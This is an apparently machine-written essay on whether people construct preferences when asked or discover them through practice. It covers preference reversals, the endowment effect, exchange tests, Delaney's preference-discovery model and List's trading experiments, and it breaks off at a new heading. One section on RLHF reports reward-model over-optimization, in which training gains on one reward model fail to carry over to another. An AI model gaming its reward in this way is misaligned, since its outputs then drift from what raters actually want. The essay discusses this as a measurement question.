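# How experience, familiarity and stakes affect whether preferences are constructed when people are asked

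## Preferences built when asked, and how that is tested

Preference construction means forming a preference while answering a question about it, based on whatever the question makes salient, instead of recalling a preference already held. The idea grew out of psychological research on decisions that began in the late 1960s. It conflicts with the usual assumptions of economics, which are that a person has a complete ranking of her options, that the ranking is transitive (if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z), and that she picks the option she ranks highest. Under these assumptions, two equivalent ways of asking her should produce the same ranking. Psychologists call this requirement invariance, and much of the evidence for preference construction comes from experiments in which it fails.

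Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, uses a story about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of people's values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, which represents the view that people have real values, as they have a body temperature, and report them with some error. The second calls pitches as they are, which represents the view that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches are nothing until he calls them, which represents the view that people construct their preferences when asked. Slovic agrees with the third view, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles.

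The usual explanation for constructed preferences is limited processing capacity. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* that consumers cannot work out a view on everything in advance, so they put one together with whatever strategy suits the task. Lichtenstein and Slovic point out in a later book, *The Construction of Preference*, that the cues consumers use can also mislead them.

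### A preference reversal, worked through

Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic took one of their best-known experiments to the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, and published it in 1973. Slovic reproduces a typical pair of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The P bet (P for probability) offers 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
- The $ bet offers 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

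Both bets pay 9 chips on average, which is (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 for the P bet and (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 for the $ bet. Each gambler first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which he or she would sell each one. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the $ bet higher about 88 percent of the time. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87 percent still put a higher price on the $ bet. Choosing one option while pricing the rejected one higher is called a preference reversal.

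This troubles economists because it implies that people's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose a gambler chooses the P bet over the $ bet, then names 10 chips as her lowest selling price for the P bet and 16 for the $ bet. (The bets are real, but the prices are invented.) *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) explains the reasoning for a similar case. If her prices are honest, she is indifferent between the $ bet and 16 chips, and between the P bet and 10 chips. Since she prefers 16 chips to 10, transitivity implies that she prefers the $ bet, which contradicts her choice. She could also lose money. If someone sold her the $ bet for 16 chips, let her swap it for the P bet, and then bought the P bet back for 10, she would lose 6 chips without playing either bet. Slovic reports that experimenters could turn some of the people who persisted in the pattern into "money pumps" of this sort.

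Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gamblers' answers, because it should produce mistakes in both directions. In a 1971 experiment with imaginary payoffs and selling prices, people chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher in 42.5 percent of all choices, and did the opposite in only 3.1 percent. Braga treats this imbalance as what needs explaining.

Slovic and Lichtenstein argue that people focus on different features when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust downward for the odds, usually not far enough. That inflates the price of the $ bet, which has a big but unlikely prize. When people choose between bets, they give the odds more weight. If this is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes are not money. When Slovic and two colleagues offered prizes such as a week's cinema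 pass or a dinner for two, the rate fell from 41 percent to 24 percent. In another experiment, Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that only about a tenth of the reversals came from intransitive preferences. The rest came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, most often an overpriced $ bet. "Overpriced" here means only that the price was too high to agree with the person's choices. Slovic does not treat the choice as the true preference and the price as the error.

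### Owners, buyers and two prices for one mug

Ownership changes people's answers too. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and saw it rise to $200 at auction. He would neither sell a bottle nor buy another at that price. People tend to keep a thing, or value it more, because they own it, a pattern Thaler named the endowment effect in 1980. It is an anomaly, a regular pattern of choice that standard preference theory rules out.

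Researchers usually measure the endowment effect with two prices. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give something up, and willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would pay to get it. The two should be nearly equal for cheap goods, which hardly change anyone's wealth, but in surveys they are often far apart. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, cites duck hunters who would pay $247 on average to prevent the loss of a habitat but wanted $1,044 to accept the loss.

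Survey respondents don't have to trade at the prices they state, though, and sellers often ask for more than they would accept. *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) therefore used markets with real goods and a control for bargaining habits. The 44 students first traded tokens, which they had no reason to grow attached to and which the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum that differed for each student. They made 12, 11 and 10 trades in three rounds, against a prediction of 11 each time, so they understood the market and did not bluff. Then every other student got a coffee mug that sold for $6 in the university bookstore. Theory again predicted 11 trades per round, but the students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2 over four rounds. The median owner would not sell below $5.25, while the median buyer would not pay more than $2.25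 to $2.75.

A further experiment showed that the reluctance came from the owners. The experimenters gave some students a mug to sell, asked others to buy one, and let a third group, the choosers, pick between a mug and the money at each price. Sellers and choosers faced the same options, but the median seller wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the median chooser valued it at $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87.

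Kahneman and colleagues explain the gap between WTA and WTP by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. They estimate that the ratio of the two weights, λ, is about 2 for small and moderate sums of money. This explanation makes the endowment effect harder to use as evidence of construction, because a person with a settled dislike of parting with things could show the same gap without constructing a preference when asked. The 1990 paper itself treats the gap as a real effect of ownership on preferences, not as a mistake. The endowment effect is therefore less direct evidence of construction than a preference reversal, where the person faces the same bets throughout and only the form of the question changes. It is still suggestive, because the gap appears when people have owned a mug for only a few minutes and were given it by chance.

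### The exchange test

People bring bargaining habits to questions about prices. The exchange test is a simpler design that uses no prices. Experimenters give each person one of two goods at random, offer to swap it for the other, and count how many people accept.

Suppose a share *p* of people prefer good A to good B, whichever one they happen to hold. Because chance decides who gets what, the share is about *p* in both groups. Among the holders of A, the people who want to swap are those who prefer B, a share of 1 − *p*. Among the holders of B, a share *p* want to swap. The average of the two swap rates is

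[(1 − *p*) + *p*] / 2 = 1/2.

The design is useful because *p* cancels, so researchers don't need to know how popular either good is. If 80 percent of people prefer A, then 20 percent of A's holders and 80 percent of B's holders should swap, and the average of the two rates is still one half. An average well below one half means something about holding a good makes people keep it.

Knetsch ran the test with students at the University of Victoria. He gave coffee mugs to a class of 76, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered each student a 400-gram Swiss chocolate bar in exchange for the mug. A class of 87 started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. Another 55 students started with neither and chose between the two.

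| Group | Ended with the mug | Ended with the chocolate | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with the mug (76) | 89% | 11% | 11% |
| Started with the chocolate (87) | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Free choice (55) | 56% | 44% | n/a |

The two swap rates average about 10 percent instead of 50. If 56 percent of students preferred the mug, as the free choosers' picks suggest, then about 33 of the mug holders and 49 of the chocolate holders should have swapped. That is roughly 82 people, but only about 17 swapped.

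Effort is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall, because a student only had to hold up a piece of colored paper to trade, and an experimenter made the exchange on the spot. Indifference is a better objection. Students who hardly care which good they have may simply keep the one they were given, and if a share *q* of the class does this, the average swap rate drops to (1 − *q*)/2. Matching Knetsch's figures would require *q* to be about 79 percent. That is a high share for a choice between a mug and a large chocolate bar, and it would mean that most of the class had no clear preference between two everyday objects, which is consistent with construction. A second experiment in the same paper makes indifference seem less likely to be the full explanation. Students who started with chocolate bars valued them at $1.83 on average, while students who started with money valued them at $0.90. To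 explain that gap, students would have to be indifferent across a range of $0.93, which is more than the buyers' entire valuation.

None of this establishes why people keep what they hold. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, call Knetsch's result an important discovery but reject the standard reading of it as evidence for prospect theory, the account of choice from which loss aversion comes. "Endowment effect" is best kept as a name for the observed pattern, whatever causes it.

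### Practice, familiarity and stakes

A moderator is a condition that makes an effect stronger or weaker. For example, in each of the three studies in *Product Category Familiarity and Preference Construction*, Coupey, Irwin and Payne (1998) found that how much the form of the question mattered depended on how well people knew the type of product. Familiarity, practice and stakes are three moderators that researchers often cite when arguing against the idea that preferences are constructed. They are easy to confuse because they often occur together, as they do for an antiques dealer.

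Practice means having done the task before, whether trading or judging, and preferably having seen how it turned out. Familiarity means knowing the object. Stakes are what a person stands to gain or lose by their answer. A person can have one of these without another. Someone who has drunk from mugs all her life may never have sold one. A couple buying their first house have a great deal at stake but no practice. A stamp dealer who moves into coins has years of practice at trading but barely knows the objects.

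Distinguishing experience, familiarity and stakes changes how the experiments above can be interpreted. Knetsch's students knew both goods, which were sold on campus and in local shops, so familiarity alone did not eliminate the effect. But they had no particular practice in trading one good for another. The casino gamblers bet their own money and may well have known a lot about gambling, but few gamblers ever have to name a selling price for a bet. Neither result is strong evidence against the economist Charles Plott's claim that practice, feedback and incentives *together* bring out consistent preferences. Comparing experienced traders with the general public, as John List has done with the exchange test, would not by itself show whether practice, feedback or incentives explained a difference between them.

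### Why this matters for ratings of AI outputs

AI developers collect preferences in bulk from raters, people who score or compare AI outputs for training or evaluation. Raters typically read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those judgments to train a model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's question. They collect raters' preferences and fit a reward model to them, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Then they train the language model towards answers that score highly. The reward model commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores.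 Fitting the model means finding scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers often reduce this to a plain win or loss before fitting, so weak and strong preferences can be recorded identically.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking its target once someone optimizes it, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups it with over-optimization in RLHF. Lambert, who calls the reward at best a proxy, gives an example from work at Anthropic in 2022. Researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Here the measure is the reward model and the target is what raters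 prefer, so the remedy would seem to be better measurement. But better measurement helps only if raters have preferences to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found many inconsistent answers in two sets of ratings. They argue that some of these are non-attitudes, answers from people who hold no view on the question, and that optimizing harder against them only fits the model more closely to measurement error. They do not say this of all ratings. Raters probably do have a stable preference when one answer is plainly better, and even a rater who picks A in 75 percent of contexts has revealed a weak one. The difficult cases are judgments that a rater puts together on the spot. If practice would lead the rater to a settled view, the rating has a target, though it may be a poor guide to it. But practice might only teach the rater to answer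 differently, and then it is hard to say what a more accurate rating would measure.

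## The discovered preference hypothesis

Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, set out in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people generally have consistent preferences, do not fully know them at first, and come to act on them through practice, feedback and incentives. In a passage that Tufano (2008) quotes in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Plott writes that people "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice". On this view, a gambler who chooses the P bet but puts a higher price on the $ bet probably has a preference that at least one of her answers gets wrong. An early choice that conflicts with later ones is then a mistake, like a wrong sum, because the right answer exists before the person finds it.

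Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, explain that the hypothesis requires underlying preferences to be free of anomalies and to be the same whichever method an experimenter uses to elicit them. Anyone who believes that preferences are constructed will reject the second condition, because they think different questions produce different preferences.

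### What practice should do to anomalies

Plott describes rationality as developing in three stages. In the first, people with little experience respond on impulse, and their choices are partly random and partly systematic in ways that look inconsistent. In the second, practice and incentives make them more aware of their situation, and their choices settle into the pattern that rational choice theory predicts. In the third, they begin to allow for other people's rationality, which matters in a market where one person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. A preference reversal involves only one person's choices, so reversals should be common among beginners and rare once people have had practice, even before they reach the third stage.

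Each of Plott's conditions serves a different purpose. Incentives penalize mistakes, which gives people a reason to think. Repetition gives them another attempt. Feedback lets them see how the last attempt went, and without it they may repeat the mistake. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2018) cites an experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker on the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between gambles that violates expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. Repeated trials reduced the violations only when participants received feedback. The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict that people will discover their preferences if they answer only once, even for a large sum, or if they answer many times without learning the results.

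The discovered preference hypothesis also does not require early mistakes to be random. Tufano notes that errors can be systematic, as when inexperienced sellers tend to ask too much. The reversals in the gambling experiments, which went mostly in one direction, are therefore compatible with Plott's view, provided that they fade.

### Learning what one likes and learning how the task works

Practice can change an answer for two reasons. In an auction, for example, a bidder may learn what she likes (value learning) or how the auction works (institutional learning). Delaney and colleagues credit both terms to a 2005 paper by Braga and Starmer.

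In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid what the item is worth to you, but newcomers don't always see this. If a mug is worth $5 to a newcomer, she might bid $3, as she would when haggling. Someone else then wins with a bid of $4, and she misses a mug she would have bought at that price. After a few rounds she bids $5. She valued the mug at $5 throughout and has only learned how to bid, but an observer who sees only her bids might conclude that she has discovered she likes the mug more than she thought.

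This is a problem for much of the evidence that people cite for Plott. An anomaly that disappears with practice may have been a misunderstanding of the task, and clearing up the misunderstanding doesn't show where the $5 came from. She might have known it for years, or constructed it that morning from a price tag in a shop window. Delaney and colleagues list, among the suggestive evidence for preference discovery, an experiment by Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux in which people's bids converged on induced values, which are values that the experimenters had assigned. These people learned how to bid, but they had no taste to discover because they had been told what the item was worth to them.

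Experiments with money pumps have a similar weakness. Loomes and colleagues describe one by Chu and Chu, in which people whose choices between bets contradicted the prices they put on them had to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. The participants soon gave consistent answers, and kept doing so with new pairs of bets. They had certainly learned that inconsistency cost them money, but they could have learned that, and adjusted one answer to match the other, without finding out which bet they preferred.

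Loomes and colleagues also distinguish repeated markets from repeated consumption. A bidder in an experimental auction usually learns the market price and whether her bid succeeded, but not how much she will enjoy the mug. To learn that, she would have to take it home and drink from it, and few experiments allow time for this. Outside the laboratory the two kinds of learning happen at once, and researchers have to separate them afterwards. Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025) attempt this in *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, using records of people's clicks as they searched for a smartphone on a large Central Asian shopping site. Shoppers also learn about the phones as they browse, so the economists have to account for that before they can attribute a shopper's change of mind to learning about herself.

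The mug experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler shows the reverse pattern. The token rounds had shown that the students had more or less learned how the market worked, yet the endowment effect was still there. This doesn't refute Plott, since the students had little chance to learn how much they valued owning the mug, but it does mean confusion about markets cannot be the whole explanation.

### A model of preferences that people never discover

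Value learning has an obstacle of its own, which is that people usually have to try a thing to find out whether they like it. Delaney and colleagues build a formal model around this. They assume from the start that Plott is right and that a consumer, Alice, has stable and consistent tastes. Her utility from a basket of goods is the sum of what she gets from each one:

u(x) = u₁(x₁; β₁) + u₂(x₂; β₂) + … + u_N(x_N; β_N)

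Here x_i is the amount of good i and β_i measures how much she likes it. The β's never change, but for most goods Alice starts out knowing only a probability distribution for her β. In each period she has a fixed income that she cannot save. Good i is available with some probability, and one good whose value she already knows, say bread, is always on sale. If she eats at least a minimum amount of a good, she learns her β for it exactly and never forgets it. Delaney and colleagues deliberately make learning this easy so that bad memory or confusing experiences can't explain any failure to learn.

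Alice will obviously try a good that looks better than the alternatives. She may also try one that looks worse, because she could be wrong about it and the knowledge would be useful later. She does so if

U − U_i < δ · φ_i

U is the most utility she can expect from today's goods, and U_i is the most she can expect if she has to include a taste of good i. The left side is therefore the utility she gives up today by tasting it. On the right, φ_i is the expected benefit, from the next period on, of knowing whether she likes the good, and δ is the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. φ_i cannot be negative, because she never has to buy the good again if she dislikes it.

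An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Alice has $1 a day and spends it on either bread or quince. Bread gives her 10 units of utility. The shop has quince on half the days. Alice thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a quince would give her 14 units and a 90 percent chance that it would give her 4, so she expects 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 units. In fact, it would give her 14.

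Trying the quince costs her 10 − 5 = 5 units today. If she turned out to like it, she would gain 4 units on each later day when the shop had it, or 2 a day on average. She gives this a 10 percent chance, so the expected gain is 0.2 a day. With δ = 0.9, the discounted total over all future days is

0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

Since 1.8 is less than 5, Alice buys bread. The calculation is the same the next time she sees a quince, so she buys bread again, and she loses 4 units every time for the rest of her life. She makes no mistake in her reasoning. She would have tried the quince if her first impression had been slightly better. Had she put the chance of liking it at 25 percent, she would have given up 3.5 units to taste it, for an expected gain of 4.5. She would also have tried it if she had been more patient, since with δ = 0.97 the expected gain from the original gamble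 is about 6.5 units.

Now suppose Alice is instead sure that quince is worth 14 when it is really worth 4. She buys one, gets 6 units less than bread would have given her, and never buys another. Experience corrects optimistic mistakes but leaves many pessimistic ones in place, so Alice should on average become too pessimistic about the things she has not tried. The model also implies that people are less likely to discover a taste for goods that are rare, expensive or in competition with attractive alternatives, and that poor or impatient people discover less. In a simpler version of the model from 2017, also titled *Preference Discovery*, Alice has a single guess about each good and takes it as fact, so she never tries anything she believes she would dislike.

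Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in a later paper also titled *Preference Discovery*, tested these predictions with 646 people online. Each person had a budget to spend on ten fictional fruits and on bread, which was always worth 65 points. The fruits were worth between 50 and 80 points, and players saw only a rough guess at each fruit's value until they bought it. Those who played for 20 rounds had tried about 87 percent of the goods by the end, and three-quarters of them tried nothing new in the last five rounds. Only 58 percent had tried every fruit that was better than bread. About a third had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but missed at least one that really was. The guesses were unbiased at the start, but by the end those for the untried fruits were too low by an average of 15 points.

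The experimenters assigned these values and the software revealed them, so the results show how people would discover their tastes if those tastes already existed, but not whether they do. The results also show that inconsistency has more than one source, since in 21 percent of choices players picked a fruit they had tried over another available fruit they knew was worth more.

The most important conclusion for preference construction, which Delaney and colleagues reach again in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), is that choices eventually settle down, though not necessarily at a person's true preferences. Stable choices therefore don't show that someone knows what she wants, because she may only have stopped trying new things.

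### Kahneman's reply and the "true self"

When Plott's paper appeared, Daniel Kahneman wrote a comment on it, which Sugden (2024) quotes at length in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. Kahneman objected that Plott never gives up the assumption of rationality. When people's behavior isn't rational, Plott treats their rationality as latent. Economists then explain the sensible choices, and psychologists have to account for the mistakes. Kahneman thought this a poor way to study the mind, and compared it to a science of vision that explained only optical illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog, for example. This error shows that they use blur to judge distance, which also helps explain why they judge it well on a clear day.

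Practice could make people's preferences more consistent even if they still construct them when asked. Slovic and Lichtenstein argue that gamblers price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting down. If so, a practiced gambler who names consistent prices might be using the same method but adjusting better. Her consistency would then be no evidence that she was reporting a price she already had.

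Kahneman had once expressed a view close to Plott's. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, he and Amos Tversky wrote that people normally correct anomalies in their preferences once they notice them. They offered no evidence for this, and Sugden suspects the claim was a tactical concession to economists. By 2015 Kahneman had endorsed libertarian paternalism, the policy of steering people towards choices they would want to make while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Sugden emailed him that year to ask whether the policy didn't also assume a latent preference.

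Kahneman answered that choices depend on context, but that people also have views about which context brings out their "true self". Most would say that they are more themselves when calm than when upset. In an example from his work with Tversky, people imagine losing either a theater ticket or its value in cash, and say whether they would buy a ticket. When Kahneman and Tversky informally asked both questions in a row, people who started with the lost ticket often refused to buy another, then changed their minds when they reached the lost cash. People who started with the lost cash said they would buy a ticket, and stuck to it. Kahneman inferred that people regard the answer about cash as the better expression of what they want.

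Another of their problems, which describes the same medical outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost, had no such resolution. People choose differently depending on the description. When they were shown this conflict, they were "dumbfounded", and neither answer seemed to them like the real one. Kahneman concluded that the true self sometimes has no preference.

Sugden replied that where the true self does have an answer, Kahneman is still attributing a latent preference to people, even if that preference doesn't meet every standard of rationality. Kahneman largely accepted this. They continued to disagree about how often people have firm views on which context expresses them best, and Sugden doubts that there is a true self to express. If people's judgment about which answer is truly theirs also changes with how they are asked, that judgment has the same problem as their original answers.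 Kahneman's informal observations don't settle whether it does.

Still, the exchange weakens the idea that preferences in general must be either discovered or constructed. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a gap in someone's preferences "uniquely resolvable" if there is exactly one way to fill it. Such gaps typically exist because the person has not yet looked or thought hard enough. Plott's hypothesis requires nearly all gaps to be like this. Kahneman thinks that some are, but that a person could fill others in more than one way without making a mistake.

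### Whether the hypothesis can be refuted

No result can count against the discovered preference hypothesis unless someone says in advance how much experience is enough. If an anomaly persists after people have made ten rounds of choices for real money, a defender of Plott's hypothesis can reply that they needed twenty rounds, clearer feedback or more money. The defender can give the same reply if the anomaly persists after twenty rounds.

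Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, ask what could distort an experiment if Plott were right, and design experiments to avoid it. They favor experiments in which each person faces only one distinct task for real, so that all the person's earnings depend on that task and no other task can interfere with it. A defender of Plott's hypothesis who accepts such a design as fair beforehand has little room to object to the result. Sugden recalls that in the tests he ran with several colleagues, people often still violated expected utility theory after repeated, paid experience of the task, in some cases in a market.

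Comparing anomalies makes it harder to blame them on too little experience. Loomes and colleagues found that the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay shrank in repeated markets, while preference reversals did not. A defender of the discovered preference hypothesis would have to explain why similar practice was enough for one and not the other. There may be an explanation, since some tasks are harder than others, but it has to be specific and testable.

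If people are discovering preferences they already have, the prices they see along the way should not affect their final bids. Tufano points out that if people are randomly assigned to markets, the average bid should then be about the same in every market, in both the first round and the last. If bids instead drift towards the price each market has produced, which is called shaping, the averages should move apart. This test can distinguish the two accounts, whereas most studies only check whether answers become more consistent, which both accounts can predict.

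Plott also defended rational choice theory more broadly, writing in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* (1986) that economists retain it because no alternative accomplishes as much. That is a good reason to keep using the theory to predict prices, but a much weaker reason to believe that a particular person, asked about a particular thing, has a preference she has yet to discover.

### What follows for measurement

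If Plott is right, a person's first answer can be wrong about the preference they will later have. Researchers can address this by letting people practice, showing them the consequences, and relying on their later answers. Under the model of Delaney and colleagues, researchers should also sometimes assign people unfamiliar options instead of waiting for people to choose them. Just repeating the question would not correct the error, because wrong answers can have perfect test-retest consistency, as Alice's would if she picked bread over quince every time she was asked.

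If the discovered preference hypothesis is wrong, a person's last answer has no more authority than her earlier ones. She has seen more cues by then, but a different series of cues might have led her to a different answer. A researcher would do better to report how much her answers change with the wording than to average them, and should also ask her which of the conflicting answers she stands by, though she may not be able to say.

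Economists face this choice when they use surveys to put a value on public goods such as clean water. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues designed a survey to test whether people have well-formed values, learn them through repetition and experience, or have arbitrary ones. If the values are well formed, one yes-or-no question about a price is enough, and an official American panel recommended this format. If people have to learn their values, the survey should let them practice and use the answers they give afterward. If the values are arbitrary, a respondent's later answers may be consistent with her earlier ones and still depend on a meaningless starting point.

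The right treatment may well differ from one judgment to the next. Someone who is unsure whether she likes quince can eat one, but she gets no comparable feedback when she says what she would pay to protect a wetland she will never visit, however many times a survey asks her.

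## Field evidence on trading experience and the endowment effect

Under Plott's hypothesis, the endowment effect should be weak among people who trade regularly for their own profit, because they have had practice, feedback and incentives together. As a student, the economist John List dealt in sportscards, which are collectible cards with pictures of athletes, and noticed that newcomers hesitated to swap their cards while experienced dealers did so readily. In a study published in 2003, he ran the exchange test at a sportscard show to see whether experience made a difference.

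### Swaps and prices at card shows

List recruited 148 dealers and visitors for an experiment described in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, a 2022 review. Each person received one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia, chosen at random, in return for filling in a five-minute survey. The items were a ticket stub from a famous game and a certificate marking a famous player's achievement, which pretests had shown people valued about equally. Participants kept their item with them while they answered the survey, and List then offered to exchange it for the other one.

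About 34 percent of the participants swapped, well short of half, but the rate varied widely with trading experience. Dealers swapped about 45 percent of the time. List divided the other visitors by how much they traded, and the experienced ones swapped 46.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for the inexperienced. To produce Knetsch's result, about 79 percent of his students would have had to keep whatever they were given. The corresponding figures are about 10 percent for the dealers and 86 percent for the inexperienced visitors.

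The dealers might have swapped freely because they saw the memorabilia as stock. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had expected in 1990 that there would be no endowment effect for goods people buy to resell. List therefore chose items he thought people would want for themselves, and 95 percent of the participants told him afterward that they would keep theirs. He found a similar pattern among people who traded collector pins at Walt Disney World's Epcot Center, and in auctions where people named prices.

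Prices measure the size of the gap between owners' and buyers' valuations, which swaps can't. In *Substitutability, Experience, and the Value Disparity*, List (2002) collected prices for ticket stubs from a 1996 baseball game, using two procedures in which people do best by stating what the stub is really worth to them. An old objection to comparing WTA with WTP is that an owner has a stub as well as her money, so she is slightly richer than a buyer and might put a higher price on the stub for that reason alone. List gave some of the buyers extra to make up the difference. Under both procedures, the gap between the two prices was much smaller among experienced traders.

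Wealth is an unlikely explanation for the gap among beginners. In the earlier mug experiment, the median owner would sell for $5.25, so she was equally happy with the mug or with $5.25. If someone had given her $5.25 instead of a mug, she should have been willing to spend all of it on one. Yet buyers, who had received neither, offered only about $2.50. For standard theory to explain both prices, a windfall of $5.25 would have to raise a student's offer for a coffee mug by $2.75, more than half of the windfall. List made the same calculation for his ticket stubs and got a more believable figure for experienced traders than for inexperienced ones.

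Sellers accounted for most of the difference that experience made. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, recalls that inexperienced people asked about $17 more for a stub than experienced people did, but offered only $2 to $4 less. He suggests that researchers could use such figures to correct survey answers. If experienced traders have the right prices, a beginner's WTA is $17 too high and her WTP about $3 too low, so the stub's true value to her is

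(17 × WTP + 3 × WTA) / 20.

Under the correction, a beginner who would sell a stub for $25 and buy one for $5 really values it at $8. This assumes that Plott is right that practice helps people discover what a stub is already worth to them. If practice instead changes what they think it is worth, $8 is only a prediction of what she would say after a few years of trading.

Experience trading cards also seems to carry over to other goods. List (2004), in *Neoclassical Theory Versus Prospect Theory*, ran three tests with nearly 500 people at a market, using coffee mugs and chocolate bars like Knetsch's. Inexperienced consumers behaved much as prospect theory predicts, while people with a lot of trading experience were more willing to part with what they had, largely as standard theory predicts. Trading baseball cards doesn't teach people how much they like mugs, so this is hard to explain as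 value learning, and experienced traders must have learned something more general.

### Whether trading changes people or attracts them

In all these studies, people had decided for themselves how much to trade. Some people may be less attached to their possessions. They would find trading easier, do more of it, and sometimes become dealers. They would swap readily in an exchange test even if they had learned nothing from practice.

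There is some evidence that willingness to swap is a personal trait of this kind. Kübler (2022) ran an exchange test in a large German household survey, giving each respondent a towel or a notebook and offering to exchange it for the other item at the end of the interview. Only 32 percent swapped. Swapping was related to stock market participation, which could reflect practice at trading, but it also predicted whether people moved home. Since moving home gives little practice at exchanging small goods, it seems more likely that some people part with things more easily in general.

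List tried to deal with this problem in his 2003 study by testing people twice. About a year after the card show, 53 people took part in a follow-up, and those who had been trading more in the meantime were also more willing to swap. The advantage of comparing a person with herself is that any lasting trait cancels out. Suppose that her willingness to swap at time *t* is

w_t = a + b × experience_t + e_t

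Here *a* is her lasting attitude to possessions, *b* is the effect of experience, and *e* covers everything else that varies over time. Subtracting the first test result from the second removes *a* and leaves *b* times the growth in her experience plus the change in *e*.

The follow-up therefore answers the objection that people with a lasting taste for trading become traders, but it doesn't rule out other changes during the same year. A collector who grew bored with his collection, for example, would trade more and care less about keeping a ticket stub. List later wrote that his attempts to separate experience from selection had relied on modeling assumptions. To avoid those assumptions, he needed to decide who got the experience.

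### An experiment that assigned experience

In September 2007, List went to a sportscard show near Chicago and recruited 60 people who made no trades in a typical month. All of them took an exchange test. List then gave half of them a parting gift of cards and memorabilia worth about $25, which he had put together after asking dealers at the show what they would want. He also gave this group a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they could prove with a dealer's receipt. The other half received neither the gift nor the tickets. Both groups took the test again in December and February, with new goods each time, and the trading group got a second gift in December.

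List and Millimet (2004) had recruited in a similar way for *The Market* and lost too many participants. This time List made people sign a promise to return and told them he would draw 20 names in February and pay $500 to each person drawn who had attended every session. Only two people dropped out, and one other missed the December test.

| Share who swapped | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
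| Rewarded for trading | 10.0% (3 of 30) | 34.5% (10 of 29) | 55.2% (16 of 29) |
| Not rewarded | 13.3% (4 of 30) | 10.7% (3 of 28) | 20.7% (6 of 29) |

The swap rate rose by 45 percentage points in the trading group and by 7 points in the other group, where two more people swapped. This suggests that people learned little from repeating the test alone. The difference between the groups in February is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.71; a difference this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time if trading had no effect). Dropouts don't explain it either, because the February rates would still have been 53 and 23 percent if the missing person in the trading group had refused to swap and the missing person in the other group had agreed.

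This is the best evidence that experience itself weakens the endowment effect, though List gives reasons to be careful with it. The groups were small, and the people in the trading group may have guessed what he wanted, since he had rewarded them for trades for five months and then offered them one more. He worried about this partly because more than half of them swapped, which the disappearance of the endowment effect can't explain. But the excess is tiny, since 16 of the 29 people swapped.

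The rewards are a more serious problem. List paid people for the number of trades they made, not for good ones, so they may have got into the habit of saying yes. Suppose a share *y* of the group accepts any swap, a share *q* refuses any swap, and the rest follow their preferences. The average swap rate is then

*y* + (1 − *q* − *y*)/2 = (1 + *y* − *q*)/2.

This equals one half whenever *y* and *q* are equal. If 30 percent of a group always kept their item and 30 percent always gave it up, the group would look rational on average, even though most of its members would be ignoring what they liked. Rewarding people for profitable trades, or having a stranger run the last test away from the show, would make this explanation easier to check.

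### Shares that investors won in a lottery

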